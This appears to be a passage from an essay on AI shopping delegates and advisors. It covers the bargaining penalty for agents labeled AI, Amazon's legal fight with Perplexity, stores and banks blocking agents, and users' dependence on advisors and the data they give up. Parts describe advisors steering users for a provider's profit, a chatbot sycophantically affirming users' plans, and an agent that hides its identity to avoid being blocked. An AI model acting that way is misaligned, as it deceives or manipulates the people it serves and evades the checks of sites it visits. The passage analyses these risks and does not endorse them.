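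Price obfuscation means making prices hard to compare. If delegates search for the lowest listed price, a shop that charges $70 plus $15 in unavoidable fees looks cheaper than one that charges $80 with no fees. Delegates that compare totals remove this advantage, but a shop can then reveal the fees only at the last step, or sell a slightly different model that no other shop stocks. The buyer's delegate then has to do more work to produce the same comparison.

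Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on people's welfare as an empirical question. Delegates that search seem more likely to create value than delegates that haggle, because a successful search finds the buyer a cheaper or better seller, while haggling mostly moves money between buyer and seller.

### Worse offers for people represented by AI

Even a good delegate may do badly if people treat it worse than they would treat its user. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested this with 2,234 people in the United States. They bargained for ten rounds in groups of three. In each round, a group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left out the third. The points were worth 25.5 pence each at the start and lost value every second. One round, chosen at random, determined each person's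 bonus.

The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people made every decision. Nobody knew their own label. The experiment therefore separates people's response to the label from their response to how an AI might bargain.

In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned about 18% less per round than players labeled Human (72.5 pence compared with 87.9). They took part in slightly fewer deals (83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2%), but most of the gap came from receiving less in the deals they did join. Opening offers already favored players labeled Human. Players labeled Human who faced one opponent with each label offered the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds, and it also appeared in deals that all three players accepted.

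The researchers found little evidence that people are more generous to an AI player when told that a person might benefit from its earnings. They told some participants that the AI players were autonomous agents and others that they might be acting for people who had delegated their decisions. The gap was 16.0 pence with the first description and 14.8 pence with the second. Mentioning the human could still matter somewhat, because the researchers narrowly failed to rule out a change of about 7 pence, the smallest they had decided to consider important (p = 0.051).

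The penalty seems to shrink as more people use an AI. Players labeled AI earned 22.3 pence less than those labeled Human when they were the only AI in their group of three, but only 11.7 pence less when two of the three were labeled AI. Players earned an average of 76.8 pence when everyone was labeled AI, close to the 80.5 pence when everyone was labeled Human. If this also holds outside the experiment, the first people to use AI delegates lose the most, and the loss shrinks as delegates become common. This would slow an arms race at the start and speed it up later.

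Participants could communicate only by proposing divisions on a grid, so a delegate could not be polite or give reasons. The stakes were small, and about 9% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI players were AI. The result concerns human counterparts. A store's automated system has no instinctive dislike of AI customers, although its owner could program it to make them worse offers.

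For someone bargaining with a private landlord or a person selling a used car, the finding favors an advisor over a delegate. The AI can draft the message and the user can send it, as Lindsey did when he asked the store for a refund. A user who prefers a delegate needs one that bargains well enough to make up for the penalty for being labeled an AI. If that penalty were 18%, the delegate would have to win about 22% more than the user could, before the penalty, to match the user's result. Hiding the AI would avoid the penalty, but it would deceive the other person, and some companies now consider it grounds for blocking an agent.

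### Amazon against Perplexity

The first major court case about such blocking concerns Comet, a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025. Comet includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Judge Milan Smith (2026) recounts in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and repeated this afterwards. A browser normally sends websites a short text that describes the software in use. Perplexity chose not to use this text to disclose that the assistant was active, so Amazon could not easily recognize and block the assistant.

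Amazon sued Perplexity AI over its shopping assistant in November 2025 under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the assistant from Amazon while the case continued. The judge thought the assistant was probably entering accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that an appeals court put the order on hold on 17 March.

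The appeals court overturned the injunction on 4 August. Its decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that the assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity's servers direct it.

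Neither of the main earlier cases quite matched these facts. In one, the court held a company liable for causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. In the other, a browser extension only recorded pages that users were viewing anyway, and the court found no violation. The judges in the Amazon case recognized that Comet's assistant does more than record, but they noted that only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, they also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of AI agents into criminals.

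As part of its claim of harm, Amazon had argued that the assistant might not pick the best product or price for the customer. The court also found this evidence weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary.

The ruling gives only limited support to a right to use an agent. It concerned a temporary order, did not require any store to let an agent in, and left Amazon free to sue for breach of contract or on other grounds. The court also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, which customers accept when they open an account. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, asked whether this leaves users themselves open to legal claims.

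Where the agent runs may matter most for other products. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, notes that agents are moving from users' computers to their providers' servers. Muse already runs on a cloud computer that Meta operates. If Meta's machines contact a store directly, Meta's claim that only the user accessed the store is weaker than Perplexity's.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Perplexity asked the district court in November to dismiss that complaint. At the hearing, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over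 AI Tool*). The judge has since dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 1 December 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The main dispute is still undecided.

### The block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, without waiting for a court, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that users who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the conditions the users had agreed to.

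Amazon complains that Meta never told it Muse would enter the store, that Muse does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Both could be true, because by Meta's account login details go into secure storage and the agent can use them without seeing them. Meta still holds them, though, and a breach could expose many customers at once. An agent that doesn't identify itself is also harder for a store to tell from a thief using a stolen password.

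Amazon compares Muse to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison suits Amazon, since a delivery app is a business with its own relationship to the restaurant. Meta could reply that Muse is more like a friend the customer sends to pick up the food. But Meta plans to charge businesses fees on purchases through Muse, which makes Muse look more like a delivery app.

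Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). A shopper who sends a delegate doesn't see the ads. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI while offering its own alternatives, Alexa for Shopping, which helps customers in Amazon's store, and Buy for Me, which buys products from other brands' websites. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Amazon says that Buy for Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends, so it claims to follow the rules it wants Meta to follow.

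If Muse identified itself and could shop without holding customers' passwords, it would be easier to separate the security objections from the commercial motive. If Amazon still refused to let it in, security would explain much less of the refusal.

### Banks and other companies

An agent's mistake can cost far more at a bank than in a shop. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said that some agents transfer money by logging in with customers' details and reading the screen. He called these methods "not secure", and the bank blocks them where it can. He warned that customers who hand over their details could be responsible if an agent does something they didn't want, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

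Liability is a real problem, because a bank that receives the right password can't easily tell whether the customer approved a transfer, the agent misunderstood an instruction, or a criminal took over the agent. If the bank had to refund every loss from an unapproved transfer, it would pay for the mistakes of software it didn't choose, but if the customer has to pay, a single error could wipe out what the agent saved them on phone bills and dress shirts over several years.

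However, agents can work without the customer's password. According to Clubic, a French technology site, European banks must provide connections that let registered services read balances and transactions with the customer's consent. For purchases, Muse pays with a single-use card number. Connections like these let a bank grant an agent some powers and withhold others, and they make mistakes easier to trace. Until a bank offers one, users can let an agent suggest transfers but should make the transfers themselves.

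Not every obstacle is deliberate. Engadget describes how several other companies treat agents:

| Company | Policy or practice |
|---|---|
| eBay | Bans agents that buy for users unless eBay has given permission |
| Delta | Has no connection that lets outside agents book flights on its website, and has not said whether it deliberately blocks any |
| Walmart | Works with Meta, but its tests for human visitors have stopped Muse by accident |
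| Zillow | Allows some agents, but its defenses against data collection sometimes catch them |
| Cloudflare, which protects websites | Since 15 September, blocks agents by default on pages with ads if the website is new to Cloudflare, though the owner can change this |
| Shopify | Lets compatible agents place an order after the buyer confirms it, while the buyer completes any identity checks |

Cloudflare's default suggests that advertising matters to many companies besides Amazon. A website funded by ads loses money each time an agent reads a page for somebody. Shopify's merchants earn money from sales, so they welcome an agent that brings a willing buyer.

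A shop that blocks AI agents risks losing customers, because an agent may send its user to a competitor. The risk is smaller for Amazon than for a small shop, since many customers will go to Amazon anyway. Blocking is therefore likely to be most common among the large firms that people most need help dealing with.

When a store blocks a delegate, the user may overpay without knowing it. Suppose Amazon blocks Muse and sells an item for $75, while the cheapest store Muse can check charges $80. Muse may truthfully report $80 as the best price it found, and the user would pay $5 more than necessary. A delegate should list the stores it couldn't check so the user can check them.

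### Counter-agents, retention offers and prices aimed at agents

Companies can also allow customers' AI agents and try to outperform them. Many companies already use AI to answer customers. Bouygues Telecom, a French phone company, announced in December 2025 that it was introducing AI agents with access to its billing and customer records. According to Clubic, it planned to avoid 2.5 million calls this year and to automate half of its contacts with customers within three years. The plans Clubic describes don't show that these customer-service agents bargain over prices. But a company whose AI can already see a customer's bill and answer the phone has built much of what an AI negotiator would need.

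Some customers already use AI agents to bargain with companies. AJ Stuyvenberg, an engineer, had ChatGPT renegotiate his Verizon internet plan after Comcast offered him a faster connection for $50 a month. After a little over an hour of chat with customer service, Verizon cut his monthly price from $94.99 to $69.99 and added a credit of $47.50, which saved him $347.50 over a year. Even after the credit, he will pay about $192 more over the year than Comcast would have charged, for a slower connection. He may have had good reasons to stay, but the deal was also good for Verizon, because a company can grant a discount and still keep a profitable customer.

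Discounts like this exist largely because few customers ask for them. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, describes Muse offering to call the writer's internet provider and "ask for the retention team", the staff who try to stop customers from leaving. If every customer's agent did this, the provider might change its prices. The following example uses Verizon's two prices, rounded.

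| | Customers who ask pay | Customers who don't ask pay | Provider's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of customers ask | $70 | $95 | $92.50 |
| 60% ask, prices stay the same | $70 | $95 | $80 |
| 60% ask, provider raises both prices | $82.50 | $107.50 | $92.50 |
| Provider ends the discount | $92.50 | $92.50 | $92.50 |

In the third row, people without agents pay for the discounts of those who have them. In the last row, people without agents save a little, and those with agents lose nearly everything they had gained. The provider's choice of response depends on its competitors. With Comcast offering $50, the provider may not be able to recover the lost revenue. In that case, agents would have made the market more competitive, and customers would keep the savings.

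These replies are predictions, as is a larger figure for insurance. According to Clubic, *Business Insider* calculated that if 5% of American car and home insurance customers used an agent and paid 10% less, insurers would lose $2.8 billion in premiums a year. That is half a percent of total premiums, so insurers could recover the loss by charging everyone else about 0.5% more. If half of customers had such agents, the other half would have to pay 10% more. The calculation leaves out any response by competitors and assumes that the agents can get 10% off.

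People who follow these industries disagree more about how firms will respond than about whether they will. JD Power's head of insurance analysis expects AI systems to work against each other, with companies using AI to keep their most profitable customers. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said companies are always a step ahead in making such processes harder. They could, for instance, require a phone call from the account holder or a written offer from a competitor before considering a discount.

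A store that recognizes a popular delegate could also respond by showing it a higher opening price than it shows people, which would be hard to notice if the user never visits the store. Stores could do this more easily if agents identified themselves, as Amazon wants. A rule requiring identification could therefore be paired with one that bars stores from charging an agent more than they would have charged its user.

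Without waiting for a law, users can check whether a store charges their delegate more by looking up the same item in an ordinary browser at about the same time and comparing the totals. A single difference may be chance, because prices change from hour to hour. If the delegate's price is higher in nine comparisons out of ten, the user should buy from that store without the delegate or send the delegate to another store.

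## Whether the user only becomes dependent on a different predictor

With an AI advisor, the user might only exchange one party that can out-predict them for another. They can check on a store by comparing a delegate's prices with those in an ordinary browser. But the company behind the delegate may be better placed than the store to take advantage of the user, because it knows what they buy everywhere, what they almost bought and why they changed their mind.

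### The objection

An advisor that refuses a $99 price on someone's behalf needs to know the most they would pay, how soon they need the item and what else they would accept. A careful buyer hides these facts from sellers. A store has to guess them from the buyer's past behavior there, while the advisor can ask the buyer and may also read their email and calendar. A good advisor will therefore predict its user better than any seller can, and the user will still be dealing with an AI that predicts them much better than they can predict it.

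Relying on an advisor may even leave the user worse off than dealing with sellers directly. Sellers compete, and each sees only a small part of a person's life. A store that learns the most someone would pay for a mattress learns little about what they would pay for car insurance. An advisor helps with both purchases, so a provider that learns how to steer the user can do so in every purchase the advisor helps with.

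The advisor can also change the preferences it predicts. A provider that wants to predict someone's coffee choices more accurately can study their tastes more closely, or it can recommend the same brand every week until they rarely drink anything else. By then the user really does prefer that brand, so they have nothing to complain about, and an audit that compares the recommendations with their current preferences will find nothing wrong.

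*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with a language model temporarily shifted people's value priorities toward personal concerns. Participants discussed a dilemma with a model and then wrote advice about it. Their advice shared more words and ideas with their own model's messages than with a matched set of other messages. This doesn't show a lasting change in what people value, but an advisor may talk to its user every day for years, which could have a more lasting effect.

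A user who no longer compares prices may forget how to do it well, which makes it harder to leave the advisor. A provider that has not exploited this dependence could still start at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone with a kind master is still not free, because they depend on the master's goodwill. On this view, even the user of a perfectly honest advisor has lost some freedom.

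### The reply

Being easy to predict often helps people. A friend who knows someone's tastes, for example, buys them better presents. Prediction harms someone only when the predictor's aims conflict with theirs and they cannot leave. In the $100 purchase, the seller's forecast hurt the buyer only because the seller gained from a higher price and the buyer had nowhere else to go. An advisor that earns nothing from the sale also knows about the $100 limit but has no reason to use it against the buyer. If the advisor does earn something, the buyer can limit the damage by switching to another advisor.

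Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, reach a similar position through their definition of disempowerment. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Deferring to an AI or losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if it has one of these effects. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. This example is reassuring partly because a GPS provider usually gains little by sending drivers to the wrong place, whereas a company that provides a shopping advisor may gain a lot by steering customers to the wrong store.

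The reply also depends on people knowing when they have a reason to leave, but most participants in the eBook experiment didn't notice the steering. A provider can create a conflict of interest by introducing commissions after users have given it years of records.

The coffee example is harder to judge because whether anything went wrong depends on whether we use the user's old preferences or their new ones. One test is whether the user would have accepted the change beforehand, knowing how it would happen and who would profit. Someone who took up running at an advisor's suggestion would probably have accepted it. The coffee drinker might have refused if they had known that the coffee company was paying for the recommendations. Users can make this test easier by writing down what they like and what they would pay for it before they start using an advisor, and rereading the list a year later.

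An advisor has far less power over a user who can easily dismiss it, which also answers much of Pettit's concern.

### What an advisor is worth to one household

A hypothetical household spends $40,000 a year and, without help, loses 5% of this, or $2,000, to sellers that out-model it. An advisor cuts that loss to 1%, or $400, but steers another 2%, or $800, to its provider's benefit. The household now loses $1,200 in total, so it is $800 better off with the advisor, even though the advisor out-models and exploits it.

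In general, let u be the share of spending that the household loses without help, a the share it still loses to sellers with an advisor, and s the share it loses to steering. The advisor is worth having if

a + s < u

With these figures, the advisor saves the household money only if s is below 4%. At 4%, the household loses $2,000 with or without the advisor. A $240 annual subscription is 0.6% of the household's spending, so it would lower the limit to 3.4%.

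This calculation supports the reply, but it assumes that u stays at 5%. Suppose the household comes to depend on the advisor and stops keeping track of prices, so that after a few years it would lose 7% on its own. The advisor could then steer away almost 6% before the household would do better without it. At that point the household would lose nearly $2,800 a year, more than it lost before it had an advisor, but quitting would leave it slightly worse off.

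The result changes if a rival advisor also cuts the loss to sellers to 1% but steers away only 1%, for a total loss of $800. Suppose switching takes time worth $200, or 0.5% of the household's spending. A household looking one year ahead should then switch as soon as its present advisor steers away more than 1.5%, however poor its own shopping skills have become. Losing those skills is therefore most dangerous where there is no good rival. But competition limits steering only if the household can detect the steering, and a 2% loss spread over hundreds of purchases is easy to miss.

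### How readily people defer to AI

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial, the largest study of what people do with a chatbot's personal advice. In the trial, 2,302 people talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most about their health, career or relationships, and a control group about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People followed high-stakes advice about as readily as low-stakes advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite the same trial with 6,474 participants and a rate of up to 79%, figures that probably come from a later version.

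These rates are self-reported, and the high rate in the control group suggests that people will readily report following an AI's suggestions even after a chat about hobbies. The personal advice also produced no lasting gain in well-being over those chats. Most relevant to the objection, people followed advice slightly more often when GPT-4o had their personal details (77.7% versus 73.6%). Those details came from a few questionnaires, and Luettgau and colleagues suggest that an AI with a long history of conversations could have a larger effect.

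A high rate of following advice doesn't necessarily mean the advice changed anything. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize, if they won it, between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The experiment involved 572 people, including the human advisors, and the lottery paid real money.

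Participants trusted the AI much more than the human advisors, but average donations did not differ significantly, at £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. The experiment can't rule out an effect, because the reported statistics are consistent with AI advice having lowered the average donation by about £10 or raised it by about £1, compared with no advice.

The AI may have changed little because it mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but in conversation it suggested an average of £36.70. Users could follow nearly all the advice of an advisor that adapts to them like this without changing any of their decisions.

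Investment advice seems to have more effect. In the experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants chose a pension portfolio and could revise it after seeing an AI's recommendation. 81% of participants revised their portfolio, and 95% of those moved in the recommended direction. They combined the recommendation with their own judgment instead of copying it. The advice changed the amount and kind of risk they took, but it did not help them bear that risk more efficiently.

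People may defer more when they lack a firm view of their own, which would explain the different results. Most people have some idea of how generous they want to be, but few know how to build a portfolio. Bargaining involves both kinds of question. Buyers usually know whether they like a pair of shoes but rarely know the lowest price the store would accept, so an advisor probably influences what they pay more than what they like.

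Sharma and colleagues looked for more extreme deference in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They had AI models rate each conversation for signs that it could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For each kind of distortion, fewer than one conversation in a thousand was rated severe. Roughly 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted on the AI's guidance against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a message that the AI had drafted, then regretted it.

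We can learn little about shopping from these low rates. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who never discovered the harm or never went back to mention it. They also rated help with low-stakes or technical tasks as harmless. Someone who let Claude choose their phone plan every year would probably not have counted as disempowered, even if every plan was too expensive. Personal relationships were the most common subject when users handed over important decisions, although money also came up often.

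The researchers also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its advisor to win users' approval may therefore encourage deference without intending to.

### Losing the skill to manage alone

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had begun using an AI that points out suspicious growths during the examination. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, some from the three months before its introduction and some from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4%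 of the later ones.

The researchers did not randomly assign which doctors gained experience with the AI, so something else may have changed at the clinics. The clinics performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, for instance, and busier doctors may find less. The doctors were also very experienced, so the result doesn't show what happens to beginners who learn with AI from the start.

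How far this carries over to bargaining is uncertain. These doctors used their skill constantly, but most people buy a car only every several years and may have little bargaining skill to lose. Shopping does teach them roughly what everyday things cost, and that knowledge could fade if a delegate does the buying. An advisor might also improve some skills. After seeing one refund request succeed, Lindsey could write the next without Muse.

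A user who loses these skills will notice the loss most when the AI is unavailable. Muse's users already have to shop unaided at Amazon. An experiment could test for this loss directly by giving half of a group of shoppers a delegate for six months, then having everyone make the same purchases without one.

### What the user gives up in data

Current agents can do more for people who give them more access. NEPM describes requests for access to email, calendars and financial accounts. Each kind of access also reveals information the agent doesn't need for the task.

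| What the user shares | What the agent can do with it | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Find receipts, sales and unwanted subscriptions | Health problems, job applications and other people's private messages |
| Bank account or spending records | Give financial advice and keep the user within a budget | Income, debts and how close the user is to running out of money |
| Calendar | Plan around appointments | Deadlines that make the user willing to pay more |
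| Conversations about purchases | Learn what the user wants | Price limits, and the arguments that change the user's mind |

Lindsey limited what he shared by keeping sensitive matters such as banking in a separate email account and by connecting his credit card, but not his bank account, to Muse. A more cautious user could forward individual receipts instead of giving the agent access to a whole inbox. That would protect more of their privacy, but an agent with such limited access would have missed Lindsey's shirt refund.

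Wells Fargo's terms now make customers who give an AI agent their login details solely responsible for anything it does, according to NEPM.

The conversations may be the most valuable data for someone who wants to steer the user. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more followed the chatbot's steering more often and reported noticing less manipulation. The correlations were modest (0.22 and −0.33), and they measured trust only after the task. Still, they warn that a company monitoring conversations at scale could identify the users who are easiest to steer. They also cite a survey in which 82% of users rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above email and social media posts.

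Sellers would pay for such information. In *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, a post for the Consumer Federation of America, Ben Winters describes AI agents as ideal for surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set the price each customer sees. The right to leave an advisor protects a household's future purchases better than its privacy, because a household that switches stops giving its old provider new information but can't easily make sure that the provider has deleted what it already has.

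### Ways to stay independent

Some precautions cost little compared with what they might save. The following table applies three of them to the household that spends $40,000. It assumes that a second advisor costs $240 a year and halves the steering. It also assumes that a model on the household's own computer is weaker but doesn't steer, and that the computer costs $1,500 and lasts five years.

| Arrangement | Lost to sellers | Lost to steering | Extra cost | Total per year |
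|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | $2,000 | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| One free advisor | $400 | $800 | $0 | $1,200 |
| The free advisor and a second one | $400 | $400 | $240 | $1,040 |
| A weaker model at home | $800 | $0 | $300 | $1,100 |
| One free advisor for 90% of spending | $560 | $720 | $0 | $1,280 |

**Portable records.** A user can keep a file of their preferences, price limits and past purchases, and give the relevant parts to a new advisor. This makes switching easier, so a provider can't steer users as much before they leave. European data protection law lets people obtain data they have provided in a machine-readable form, but this right generally doesn't cover what a company has inferred from that data, and those inferences may be what makes the old advisor useful. Keeping the file up to date takes time, and anyone who steals it learns a great deal about the user. None of the experiments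 above tested portable records, so the case for them rests on this reasoning about incentives.

**Local models.** A model that runs on the user's own device doesn't need to send conversations to its developer, and the developer can't change it unless the user installs an update. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider this essential for a watchdog, which has to read every message. They chose an open-weight model, which anyone can download, partly for this reason, but they did not test people running it at home. Even at half a byte for each of its 70 billion parameters, the model needs about 35 gigabytes of memory, more than most household computers have. A smaller model would fit but might give worse advice.

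Local models can still be biased by their training, and a delegate still reveals some information to every store it contacts. A seller can also download the same model and practice against it, just as it could practice against a popular online delegate.

In theory, competing advisors can make up for each other's biases, provided they aren't all biased in the same direction. The main privacy risk of adding a second advisor is that two companies may learn everything about the user instead of one. The user can avoid much of this risk by showing the second advisor only the final offer and asking what is wrong with it. Researchers have tested a version of this, a watchdog from a separate provider, with some success. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a watchdog's owner could use the same warnings to steer people, so the watchdog needs auditing too.

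In a British survey, 18% of adults and 40% of Gen Z said they had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without getting a second opinion, according to Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026). Uswitch runs a price comparison site, so it benefits if people hesitate to rely on chatbots alone.

In the table, regularly making a tenth of its purchases without help costs the household an extra $80 a year. In return, it gets practice and an idea of what it would lose by quitting the advisor. Small, returnable purchases are the safest ones to make unaided. The colonoscopy study suggests that skills can fade, but it didn't test whether occasional practice preserves them.

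An easier exercise is to write down a choice or a fair price before asking the advisor. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review experiments in which making people commit to a judgment first reduced overreliance on AI more reliably than explanations did. But in one study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three methods of making people think first all failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The pension participants had also chosen a portfolio before they saw the advice, and most still moved toward the advice. Users who write down their first choice can at least see how far the advisor has moved them and, over a year, whether it usually moves them toward higher prices.

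**Explanations that teach.** People pay some attention to an AI's reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. But good-sounding reasons can make people accept wrong advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. They also cite research in which people learned from AI recommendations only if they actively thought about them.

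The design of the advice also matters. *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), a Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) experiment with 3,793 British and American adults, included AI advice that encouraged people to reflect on their decisions. BIT concludes that AI can slow hasty decisions but can also supply a plausible reason for a bad one. In one scenario, where people chose a meeting room, seeing AI advice made them less likely to be influenced by sunk costs.

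An explanation such as "two nearby shops sell this for $80" would be useful to a buyer, who can check it in a minute and remember to look there next time. "This is a fair price for the quality" is hard to check and teaches the buyer nothing. Explanations take time to read, so it makes sense to ask for them mainly for large or frequent purchases.

A general reminder to be skeptical may also help. In two American studies with 1,992 and 1,216 participants, a short warning before a conversation with a persuasive AI reduced the AI's effect on people's views by about 46%, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). However, the warning and labels in the eBook experiment had no clear effect. People may resist more when an AI challenges their opinions than when it helps them find something to read. Shopping is closer to the eBook experiment,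 so the main reason to include a reminder there is that it takes very little effort.
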